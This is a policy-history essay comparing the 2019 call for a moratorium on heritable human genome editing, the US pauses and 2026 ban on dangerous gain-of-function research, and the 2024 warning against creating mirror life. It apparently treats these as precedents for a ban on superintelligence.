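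3. The country evaluates the use openly and decides whether it is justified, on social and ethical grounds as well as scientific and medical ones.
4. The country establishes that there is broad societal consensus within its borders that the use is appropriate.

The pause would apply only to edited eggs, sperm or embryos intended for a pregnancy. Laboratories could still edit embryos for research, and somatic treatments for diseases such as sickle-cell disease could continue. Time magazine first described a halt to "all studies" that edit human eggs, sperm or embryos, but gave the narrower scope later in its report. The difference matters because researchers would need embryo studies to find out whether editing is safe.

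An international body, perhaps attached to the WHO, would help countries consult one another. According to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019), a committee of experts in biomedicine, ethics and the social sciences would report regularly on new developments. Neither the body nor the committee could refuse permission.

Under the call, scientists would also pledge publicly not to start clinical work without advance notice, full transparency and national approval, and to report any unsanctioned attempt they learned of. The reporting commitment was a response to the He affair, in which dozens of people had known or had suspicions about the experiment and none had alerted the authorities. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, the Spanish geneticist Lluis Montoliu pointed out that none of the scientists who had known about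 He's experiment had signed the call.

If a country did nothing after the five years, only the ban without exceptions would expire. Its promise not to approve heritable editing would still stand. The proposal was therefore a conditional ban with a minimum length, but the number of years was easier to remember than the conditions. Chin, Nguma and Ahmad later wrote criteria for future trials on the basis that a five-year moratorium was about to run out. A medical ethicist who replied to them in *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* thought their criteria too strict, but he also wrote that a "5-year international moratorium" had followed He's experiment, though governments had never agreed to one.

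### From the world's consensus to one nation's

The organisers of the 2015 summit had not made clear whose consensus they wanted. Lander and his co-authors proposed that a country wanting to proceed should judge whether its own people agreed. Other countries would have a right to be heard but no vote.

This made the condition easier to apply, because a country has a parliament, courts and often a procedure for referendums, whereas nobody can speak for humanity as a whole. It also meant that objections in one country could not keep a treatment from families in another. The authors hoped countries would still pay attention to foreign opinion, writing that nations might choose different paths but would proceed openly and "with due respect to the opinions of humankind".

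The disadvantage is that each government would decide for itself whether it had reached consensus. Officials in a country that hoped to attract fertility patients or biotechnology companies would have a reason to declare consensus when there was only a narrow majority, and no outside body could overrule them.

Dictatorships pose a further problem. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) notes that only about 57% of countries were democracies in 2017, and expresses hope that international opinion would make the others reluctant to go ahead while most of the world was opposed. But a government that censors its press could easily announce that its citizens agreed, and two years of foreign criticism might not change its mind.

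The proposal also left open how much agreement would count as broad, and Baylis's standard, more than a majority but less than unanimity, gives no figure. According to an essay on the website of UCLouvain, a Belgian university, even a single nation is unlikely to reach such a consensus, because some people grant embryos the same moral status as persons and others do not. If a determined minority can prevent consensus, a country with substantial religious opposition could not opt out in practice. If an ordinary vote in parliament is enough, the consensus requirement adds little to normal lawmaking.

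### How a country would have allowed one use

Australia's Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act of 2002 already makes heritable changes to a human cell punishable by up to 15 years in jail (Perrin and Burgio 2019, *Experts call for halt to CRISPR editing that allows gene changes*). The five-year pause would therefore have changed nothing there, but the later steps would have given Australians a procedure for deciding whether to revise the Act.

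Suppose Australia wanted to allow editing to prevent Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that can be inherited through a single faulty copy of a gene. Most carriers can already avoid passing it on by having their IVF embryos tested. But a very small number of people have two faulty copies, so all their embryos will inherit the disease. Australia might limit its proposal to these people, since it would have to compare editing with the alternatives. The table assumes that governments had adopted the plan as soon as *Nature* published it.

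| Step | What Australia would have had to do | Earliest completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Approve no clinical use | March 2024 |
| Notice and consultation | Announce the proposed use and discuss it with other countries | March 2026 |
| Evaluation | Publish and weigh the evidence on safety, alternatives and social effects | March 2026, if it overlapped with the consultation |
| Consensus | Establish that Australians broadly accept editing for this group | No set time |
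| Change in the law | Amend the 2002 Act in parliament | No set time |

The first trial could not have started until at least seven years after the proposal. Regulators would then have had to approve the trial, and doctors would have had to find couples willing to take part. Australia would not have been obliged to stop even if its neighbours had objected strongly during the two years of consultation.

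To allow editing for cystic fibrosis as well, Australia would have had to give a new notice and establish consensus again, but not repeat the five-year pause. Supporters could reasonably call this careful, since voters might accept one use and reject the next. But a country that wanted to allow editing for dozens of diseases would have needed dozens of consultations, and people might have stopped paying attention long before the last one.

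The consensus step would have been the hardest. A survey could have measured how many Australians approved, and a citizens' jury, such as the one that met in Canberra in 2021, could have shown what they thought after hearing the evidence. Ministers could not have learned from either whether the remaining opponents were few enough for a consensus. In practice, parliament's vote on the Act would probably have settled that question, and a majority of one would have been enough to change the law.

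### Objections from scientists

Francis Collins, director of the NIH, backed the proposal in the same issue of *Nature*. Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019) quotes his statement that the moratorium should take effect immediately. Collins told *Time* that it was "a very narrow prohibition" and that somatic treatments should go forward vigorously. His support carried weight, but it required no change in what the NIH funded, because US law already barred the agency from funding research on human embryos.

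David Baltimore had worked with Berg on the limits of 1974 and 2015 but disagreed with him this time. Baltimore thought heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he had called a ban "draconian" and saw no need for a moratorium. He accused the signatories of turning the issue into "one of semantics" (Cohen, 2019, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*). Helen O'Neill, a molecular geneticist at University College London, argued that a global ban effectively existed because so many countries already prohibited the practice. She worried that a formal moratorium would discourage funders from supporting useful research.

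The presidents of the two US academies and the Royal Society expressed no view on whether there should be a moratorium. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they shared the signatories' concerns, pointed to the international commission they were setting up to write the standards, and recognised the need "to achieve broad societal consensus before making any decisions". They therefore still endorsed the consensus condition in 2019, but they gave nobody the job of finding out whether society agreed.

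Jennifer Doudna also preferred standards. In BioCentury's *Talk less, do more* (2019), she said that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no route to responsible use. This criticism fits the 2015 clause, which she had signed, better than it fits the 2019 proposal, which suggested five years and included steps for proceeding afterwards. A year later she gave a more persuasive reason in an interview with Kearney, *A Viable Path Toward Responsible Use* (2020). She said that she and her colleagues had effectively called for a moratorium in the spring of 2015, without using the word, and that He Jiankui had ignored it. She wanted rules that governments could enforce, an anonymous line for reporting concerns to a body such as the WHO, and a clear statement that confidentiality agreements do not bind anyone who has severe ethical concerns.

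Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, argued in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* that a moratorium would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, who had acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. Jin-Soo Kim, a South Korean biologist who had helped to organise the Hong Kong summit, thought investigating and punishing He would do more good. Both were reasonable arguments about He himself, but Lander and his co-authors had also addressed governments. The promise to report unsanctioned work might have affected the people He Jiankui confided in.

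A commentary in Medical Xpress (2019) also called the fixed five-year period arbitrary, since nobody could be certain that editing would still be unfit for clinical use in five years. The commentary found it odd that scientists had called for public input without first asking the public whether it wanted a moratorium. BioCentury's editors, who hoped to see heritable editing succeed, objected that nothing in the plan would make the five years productive. Lander had told them that the period reflected the time needed to resolve the safety questions, consider the wider issues and set up a system of governance. Yet no government had committed money, and nobody had agreed who would do the experiments or judge the results. The editors proposed a jointly funded international programme of laboratories, which they compared to the International Space Station.

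The editors' criticism identified the plan's most serious practical weakness, which was that a pause allows time for research but doesn't ensure that any happens. US law barred federal funding for the embryo studies that would have answered the safety question, so any American contribution would have had to come from private funds.

### Objections that the plan was too weak

Other critics thought Lander and his co-authors had conceded too much. The Center for Genetics and Society wanted a legally binding international prohibition and was disappointed that the authors had rejected one as too rigid and too hard to negotiate. It still regarded a moratorium as the minimum. Its staff also noted that the commentary had three sections on technical, scientific and medical matters but only three paragraphs on ethical and social ones.

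Hille Haker, a theologian at Loyola University, objected that a moratorium should not state its own outcome in advance. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign group, called the plan "part of a technocratic procedure for manipulating public opinion". That charge lacks evidence, and the plan allowed any country to keep its ban forever. Haker's concern is more reasonable, because the proposal described in detail how a country could permit heritable editing, which might make public discussion seem like a stage on the way to approval.

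Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, wanted substantial penalties for breaking the moratorium and public money for citizens' deliberation. Benjamin Hurlbut hoped that countries would adopt the plan but warned that they had invested heavily in the science and very little in ways of consulting the public about it. Both were making the same complaint about consensus that BioCentury had made about safety, which is that five years may pass without a discussion if nobody pays for one.

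### The word "moratorium"

The WHO's expert committee held its first meeting in Geneva five days after the commentary appeared. Its 18 members agreed that it would be "irresponsible at this time" for anyone to proceed with clinical use, but they did not endorse the call. Margaret Hamburg, a co-chair and former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, told reporters that she did not think "a vague moratorium" was the answer. The committee instead proposed a public register of all research on human genome editing (Cohen 2019, *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments*). It hoped that journals and funders would give the register some force by requiring registration.

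In July the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice. WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019) records his view that no regulator anywhere should approve more such work "until its implications have been properly considered". This was in effect a moratorium, but a vaguer one than Lander's. It set no minimum period and did not require consensus, and nobody was responsible for deciding when the implications had been properly considered.

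Lander called the dispute about the word "moratorium" "boring". He agreed with O'Neill that something like a moratorium already existed, and urged people to admit it and discuss what should come next. He also accepted that the pledge had no legal force, since nobody could "legally drag a country to jail", and relied on international disapproval to enforce it. In Scientific American he gave another reason for the call, saying that some scientists had focused on regulatory approval instead of societal consensus, which showed the need for clearer lines.

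The word "moratorium" did matter to some readers. Lawyers and ethicists might agree that a practice is irresponsible for now but disagree about when that will change. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argued that a moratorium must state what it covers and how it ends. They thought it needed either a fixed term or an event that would end it, so a permanent or open-ended moratorium was a contradiction. By that test, Lander and his co-authors had done better than the WHO, though their final condition depended on an event that nobody knew how to recognise.

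Kaan and his colleagues nevertheless opposed a moratorium. They argued that researchers might move to countries with looser rules, and that honest scientists might suffer by association with the work it stopped. They thought treaties would work little better, because states can refuse to sign or withdraw, and negotiations might take so long that the science would have moved on. They recommended an "informed adaptive consensus", an agreement among scientists, ethicists and others directly involved that would change as knowledge grew. Journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, fund or offer anything outside it.

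These institutions could act faster than parliaments. But Kaan and his colleagues distinguished their consensus from broad societal consensus, which they considered misleading because poverty and other inequalities exclude much of the world from the discussion. They are right about the exclusion, but their proposal would do nothing to remedy it. It would return the decision to the professional community that made it at Asilomar, with more ethicists included.

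### National laws and the US budget rider

National laws have done far more than any international appeal to restrict heritable editing. In a 2019 article for a magazine of the National Academies, Baylis cited a 2014 survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned the practice by law and four banned it in guidelines. The United States banned it in practice, and the remaining nine had ambiguous rules. Lander and his co-authors counted about 30 countries with prohibitions. A 2020 survey by Baylis and three colleagues found 70 countries with clear policies against heritable editing and another five that prohibited it with exceptions.

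The higher figure came mainly from looking at more countries, so it does not show that governments followed the 2019 call. It does support O'Neill's argument that the limit already existed in law. It also means that legislators in most countries would have had to repeal or amend a law to use the proposed opt-out, as in the Australian example. Kaan and his colleagues caution, based on a survey of 18 countries, that some bans were not absolute and that other rules were too vague to give clear guidance.

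Baylis drew a stronger conclusion from the 2014 figures, writing that if there was any political consensus, it was that countries should prohibit heritable editing. But many of the laws behind those figures date from before CRISPR, and some legislators were thinking of human cloning when they passed them, so they are weak evidence of what people now think about editing an embryo to prevent a particular disease.

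In the United States, a rider that Congress attaches to a budget law bars the FDA from spending money to review any application for a trial involving an embryo with a heritable modification. The agency must treat such an application as never received, and nobody may lawfully start the trial without the agency's clearance. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to which Doudna attributed the US ban in her interview with Kearney, is a separate provision that bars federal funding for research that harms or destroys human embryos. Neither provision prevents a company from editing embryos in a laboratory at its own expense.

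Congress first passed the FDA rider in December 2015, and it lapses unless Congress renews it with each year's budget. The moratorium that Lander and his co-authors proposed would instead have continued in any country that did nothing. The rider nearly lapsed in the spring of 2019, when a House subcommittee dropped it from its draft bill, but the full committee put it back in June.

The rider also sets no condition for its removal, so neither proof of safety nor a national consensus would automatically end it. A majority in Congress can remove it for any reason, without consulting other countries. For more than ten years, this temporary measure has stopped American trials more effectively than any of the carefully argued conditions that experts have written.

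### Companies, and a call for ten more years

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in that work. Wei Wensheng, a CRISPR researcher in Beijing, had given the same reason for signing the 2019 call.

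The three organisations asked for ten years, twice the length that Lander and his co-authors had suggested. The American society had previously been one of the few bodies to encourage societal consensus, in a joint statement with its Japanese counterpart, but this time its main request was for a fixed number of years. A ten-year moratorium has a clear end date, but it would end in 2035 regardless of what scientists had learned by then or what the public wanted.

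The organisations had reason to act because investors had begun to show interest in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley, California, in June 2025, where around 100 scientists, entrepreneurs and prospective parents discussed genetic engineering for human reproduction. Some participants wanted to prevent disease, and some were openly interested in making people smarter and stronger. The organisers asked attendees not to reveal who had spoken, but later released some videos. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that tests IVF embryos, predicted that historians would remember the meeting as a moment when humans took control of their own evolution.

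Undark names three American startups that had considered developing embryo editing for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what Cathy Tie, one of its founders, called a "co-founder conflict". Tie then started Origin Genomics, which has a laboratory in New York.

*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (NPR, 29 September 2026) reports on a visit to Origin's laboratory. Couples whose families carry life-threatening genetic disorders had donated embryos to the company. Its scientists extract stem cells from the embryos and test which editing molecules might correct the faults safely. They also test editors on cells carrying a mutation for breast cancer. Tie calls the approach revolutionary and says it may be time to reconsider the US ban. NPR describes the work as still at a very early stage, and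 nothing in the article suggests that Origin is ready to start a pregnancy.

The technology has improved, however. *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports on two recent studies that used base editing on human embryos. Base editing, invented in the laboratory of David Liu, another of the 2019 signatories, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both, which in embryos can cause large unplanned changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did not take part in the studies, said that six years earlier she had seen no future for editing human embryos. She now thinks it might one day be possible to treat IVF embryos, although the newspaper stresses that many obstacles remain.

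Better laboratory results are relevant to only one of the conditions in the 2019 plan. Tie may persuade people that editing is safe and persuade Congress to let the rider lapse. The FDA could then legally consider a trial without anyone having notified other countries or established that Americans agreed to it.

No government is known to have given the public notice that Lander and his co-authors described, or to have claimed that its people have reached a consensus. China's 2024 guidelines make consensus a condition, but Chinese officials have not declared it met. South Africa came closest to allowing heritable editing. Its 2024 guidelines on health research ethics set conditions for research on it, and Baylis and Katie Hasson argued in The Conversation that year that the country appeared to be the first to permit such research explicitly. Lawyers disagree about whether a section of South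 Africa's National Health Act, written to stop reproductive cloning, prohibits it anyway.

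## The pauses on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

Researchers and the US government have halted some work on dangerous viruses three times since 2012. Influenza researchers paused voluntarily in 2012, the government froze new funding in 2014, and it suspended federally funded projects in 2025. Each pause could end once researchers or officials finished certain tasks, such as reviewing safety rules or writing a new policy, and none required consensus.

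Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger properties, but the dispute is about work that could make a virus deadlier or more contagious. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a history of the US rules, that the breadth of the term complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

### The influenza researchers' pause

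In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had produced versions that could spread between mammals. The board, which had no power to block publication, first advised the journals to leave out some details. In March 2012 it voted unanimously to support full publication of one revised paper and by 12 to 6 to support the other.

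By then the research had stopped. On 20 January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The halt also covered experiments with the live viruses that the two laboratories had already made. The board's chair, Paul Keim, promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka. They partly modelled it on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

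The researchers later said they had wanted time to explain the public-health benefits of the work, to describe how laboratories limited the risks, and to let governments and other organisations review their policies. They could do the first two without convincing anyone. The reviews were up to others, but the researchers did not ask for any particular result.

The researchers extended the pause beyond 60 days. In October 2012 three of them called for it to end, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others were close (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). But the countries that had decided disagreed on the laboratory safety level required. Fouchier and colleagues reported that a Dutch advisory commission still considered an enhanced level 3 laboratory adequate, while Canada's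 public health agency required level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could pass efficiently between people.

The 39 original signatories and one more declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. They told scientists not to restart in countries, including the United States, whose governments had not yet decided on the conditions for the research, or on US-funded work abroad. Kawaoka therefore could not yet resume his own studies, as WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported. HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013) quotes Fouchier as saying, less carefully than in the letter, that "all of the conditions" were believed to have been met.

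The researchers whose work the pause had stopped were also the ones who judged that it could end. Anthony Fauci agreed with them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*, but his institute had funded both experiments. The researchers did not claim the right to overrule any government, and they told colleagues to wait for national approval, but an escaped virus would not stay in the country that had approved the work. This is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties acts and all of them bear the risk.

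Within a month, on 21 February 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, published a framework for deciding whether to fund this kind of H5N1 research. Proposals had to meet seven criteria, including that the virus could arise naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the question. Reviewers at the department, a level above the agency that wanted to fund the work, judged whether proposals met them. In August HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China.

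### Rival groups of scientists

In 2014 two leading US government biological institutions, the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported several accidents. Staff had shipped anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. Someone also found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone for 35 years. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they weakened confidence in containment, which the Asilomar participants had relied on to restart their work.

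Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens "until there has been a quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. It added that such research often produces unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits "difficult to assess accurately".

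The Cambridge group was asking for evidence, but someone would still have had to judge whether an assessment was credible. Scientists for Science doubted that an accurate one was possible, and members of the Cambridge group might have rejected one that favoured their opponents. So if the government had adopted the group's wording, the two sides could easily have deadlocked over whether the condition had been met.

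### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause would last "until a robust and broad deliberative process is completed", and that process had to lead to a new policy on gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* took this to mean that the moratorium would continue until the executive branch adopted a policy.

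This wording settles several questions that the 2025 statement on superintelligence leaves open. The government would decide when the condition was met, and the pause would continue if officials did nothing. Officials had to consult scientists, but no scientist had a vote. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause applied only to people seeking federal money, though the government encouraged everyone else to join it.

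Officials allowed six months for the NSABB to write recommendations and the National Academies to hold a conference on them, and three more for the government to write its policy, but the work took more than three years.

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | First public symposium | National Academies |
| March 2016 | Second public symposium | National Academies |
| April 2016 | Analysis of risks and benefits | Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor |
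| May 2016 | Recommendations for oversight | NSABB |
| January 2017 | Guidance on the reviews that departments must set up | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| December 2017 | Review framework, which ended the pause for its own funding | HHS |

The NSABB defined the research of concern by the pathogen it might create, not by a list of viruses. Research would need extra review if it could reasonably be expected to create a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Some scientists objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties beforehand, or the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to have to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it. A regulator deciding which AI training runs might lead to superintelligence would face the same objection and could give the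 same answer.

The NSABB also listed eight principles that every such project must satisfy. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, the pathogen had to be one that could arise by natural processes, and the work had to be ethically justifiable. The White House kept most of this but asked only that the pathogen be a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic", since a future pandemic might come from something that had not evolved naturally. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine production outright, whereas the NSABB had only expected that such work would not usually need review. HHS turned the principles into criteria for reviewers to consider along with other factors. Epstein thinks this wording might have let reviewers trade one principle against another, though he does not know whether they ever did.

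HHS lifted the pause only for itself. No other department set up an equivalent review, so the 2014 pause still applied to the rest of the government. Epstein stresses that this does not mean other agencies had been funding such research or planned to. It does show that a ban of this kind stays in place by default until officials do the work required to lift it. Leaving the pause in place at other departments apparently inconvenienced no one.

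The government never required the rival groups of scientists to agree. It gathered their arguments, paid for the kind of assessment the Cambridge group had asked for, and left the decision to officials. The dispute was unresolved when the pause ended, and it has outlasted two more US policies. In August 2026 the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential to fighting future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped develop.

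If the 2014 condition had been broad scientific consensus, as in the statement on superintelligence, the pause would probably not have ended in 2017. Supporters of the Cambridge group's position might have welcomed a longer pause. The government could reach a decision because it required only a process, but people who still opposed the research had no reason to consider the question settled.

### How the HHS reviews worked

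HHS reviewed four projects under its framework between 2018 and 2024. In 2018 it approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes meant to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. It funded only the less risky parts of a third, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024.

People who had helped write the policy were surprised that HHS reviewed so few projects, fewer than one a year. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category HHS was supposed to review. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions were doing such research. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was never sent for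 review. Epstein finds neither explanation "very reassuring".

A project came under the framework only if someone decided that it did, usually the agency that wanted to fund it. The best-known dispute about such a decision concerned a bat coronavirus project that the NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if any of their modified viruses grew much better than the original. This decision came under intense scrutiny after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. The NIH has said that the project could not have produced the pandemic virus, whose origin remains unproven.

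At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Paul meant research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required HHS review. Epstein thinks the NIH was entitled to decide as it did, because the definition required so much judgment. The episode still exposed a weakness in the system, since the NIH had an interest in the project and also decided whether it needed independent review.

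Outsiders had little opportunity to check such decisions. In January 2020 the government asked the NSABB how to balance security against transparency when disclosing information about these projects, but suspended the request so that members could work on the COVID-19 response. The framework also covered only federally funded research. The White House guidance of January 2017 had raised the possibility of extending oversight to other laboratories, which would have required new regulations or a new law.

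### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy covering both pandemic pathogens and the wider category of research that others could misuse. It still applied only to government-funded work. Epstein's main objection is that it omitted what he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, part of every US framework for pandemic pathogens since 2013. The principle says that nobody should build a pathogen that would be very unlikely to cause a pandemic if nobody built it, because research on such a pathogen creates a danger and offers little protection. The policy still required that the benefits justify the risks, but a hopeful reviewer could more easily decide that a project met that requirement.

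In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. They missed the deadline, and a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, criticized the delay. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order, and the government published it eight days later.

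The suspension continued throughout the delay. The officials lost nothing by missing the deadline, while the researchers whose projects they had stopped had to wait. The 2014 pause had overrun in the same way. In both cases, the government set a date for officials to finish their work but no date for the pause to end.

### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned part of the suspension into a ban. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. To count, the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya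 called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

No finding or agreement would end this ban. The White House must review the policy at least every four years but may renew the ban each time. Researchers who expected the suspension to lead to new conditions for their work have instead been refused permission for the most dangerous projects.

Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but whose status is uncertain, can still receive money after a single independent body has reviewed them to make sure they are not dangerous gain-of-function research. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may also check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that the rules do not apply to them. These provisions address the main weaknesses of the HHS system, though the funding agency still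 makes the final decision. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The suspension was still in force in early October 2026, when some scientists had been waiting for about seventeen months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, states that the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists, and that projects already flagged will stay paused until then. The government gave itself until 18 October to set up the body. The deadline for the guidance is less clear, because the policy allows 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH is using the shorter period, which ends on 17 November.

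The new policy has divided opinion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as warning that the policy's broad categories will impede the country's response to infectious disease. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the prohibition and the independent review of borderline cases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules on what the government will fund.

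Their concern is reasonable. Under the policy, an outcome is a real possibility if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no figure, so two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Unless they do, the dispute between the two groups of scientists may move into the review body, whose members would have to settle it one project at a time.

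Research without federal money remains largely outside the rules. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report such work even when somebody else pays for it, but the government only encourages other laboratories to follow similar procedures. The 2025 order called for a strategy on non-federal research within 180 days. The 2026 policy assigns the question to a working group and states that stopping all such research would take a new law. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar law from the start, because the companies closest to building it do not depend on government grants.

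## The call not to create mirror life

The US policy of July 2026 that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research extends the ban, in a footnote, to the "creation of mirror organisms". Nobody has yet made mirror life, which would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. The best-known warning against creating it came in December 2024 from 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build it.

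### What mirror life would be

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed units. Their enzymes and immune cells recognise molecules largely by shape, so they often cannot act on the mirror-image version. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

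Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium could. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. It would exist only if somebody built it. The 38 scientists thought that this was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* suggests that it may not happen for several decades.

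### The warning of December 2024

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argue first that mirror bacteria might evade immune defences. In experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies, and many other defences in people, animals and plants also depend on the handedness of molecules. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might get in the same way and multiply unchecked.

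They might also have few enemies outside the body, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them and many predators might be unable to consume them. Adamala and colleagues compared mirror bacteria to an invasive species and could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. New antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop bacteria spreading and evolving through whole ecosystems.

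The benefits looked small by comparison. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways.

Several of the signatories were giving up a goal of their own. According to Asimov Press, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, and the group included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 for work on mirror cells. Most of the group at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Scientists seldom argue against research they have been paid to do, so their change of mind is better evidence of the danger than a warning from outsiders would be. But the 38 chose to write together, so their agreement does not show how many other biologists share their view.

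### The condition and the burden of proof

Adamala and colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They recommended that authorities forbid research with that goal and that funders refuse to pay for it, and they offered the recommendation as a starting point for discussion.

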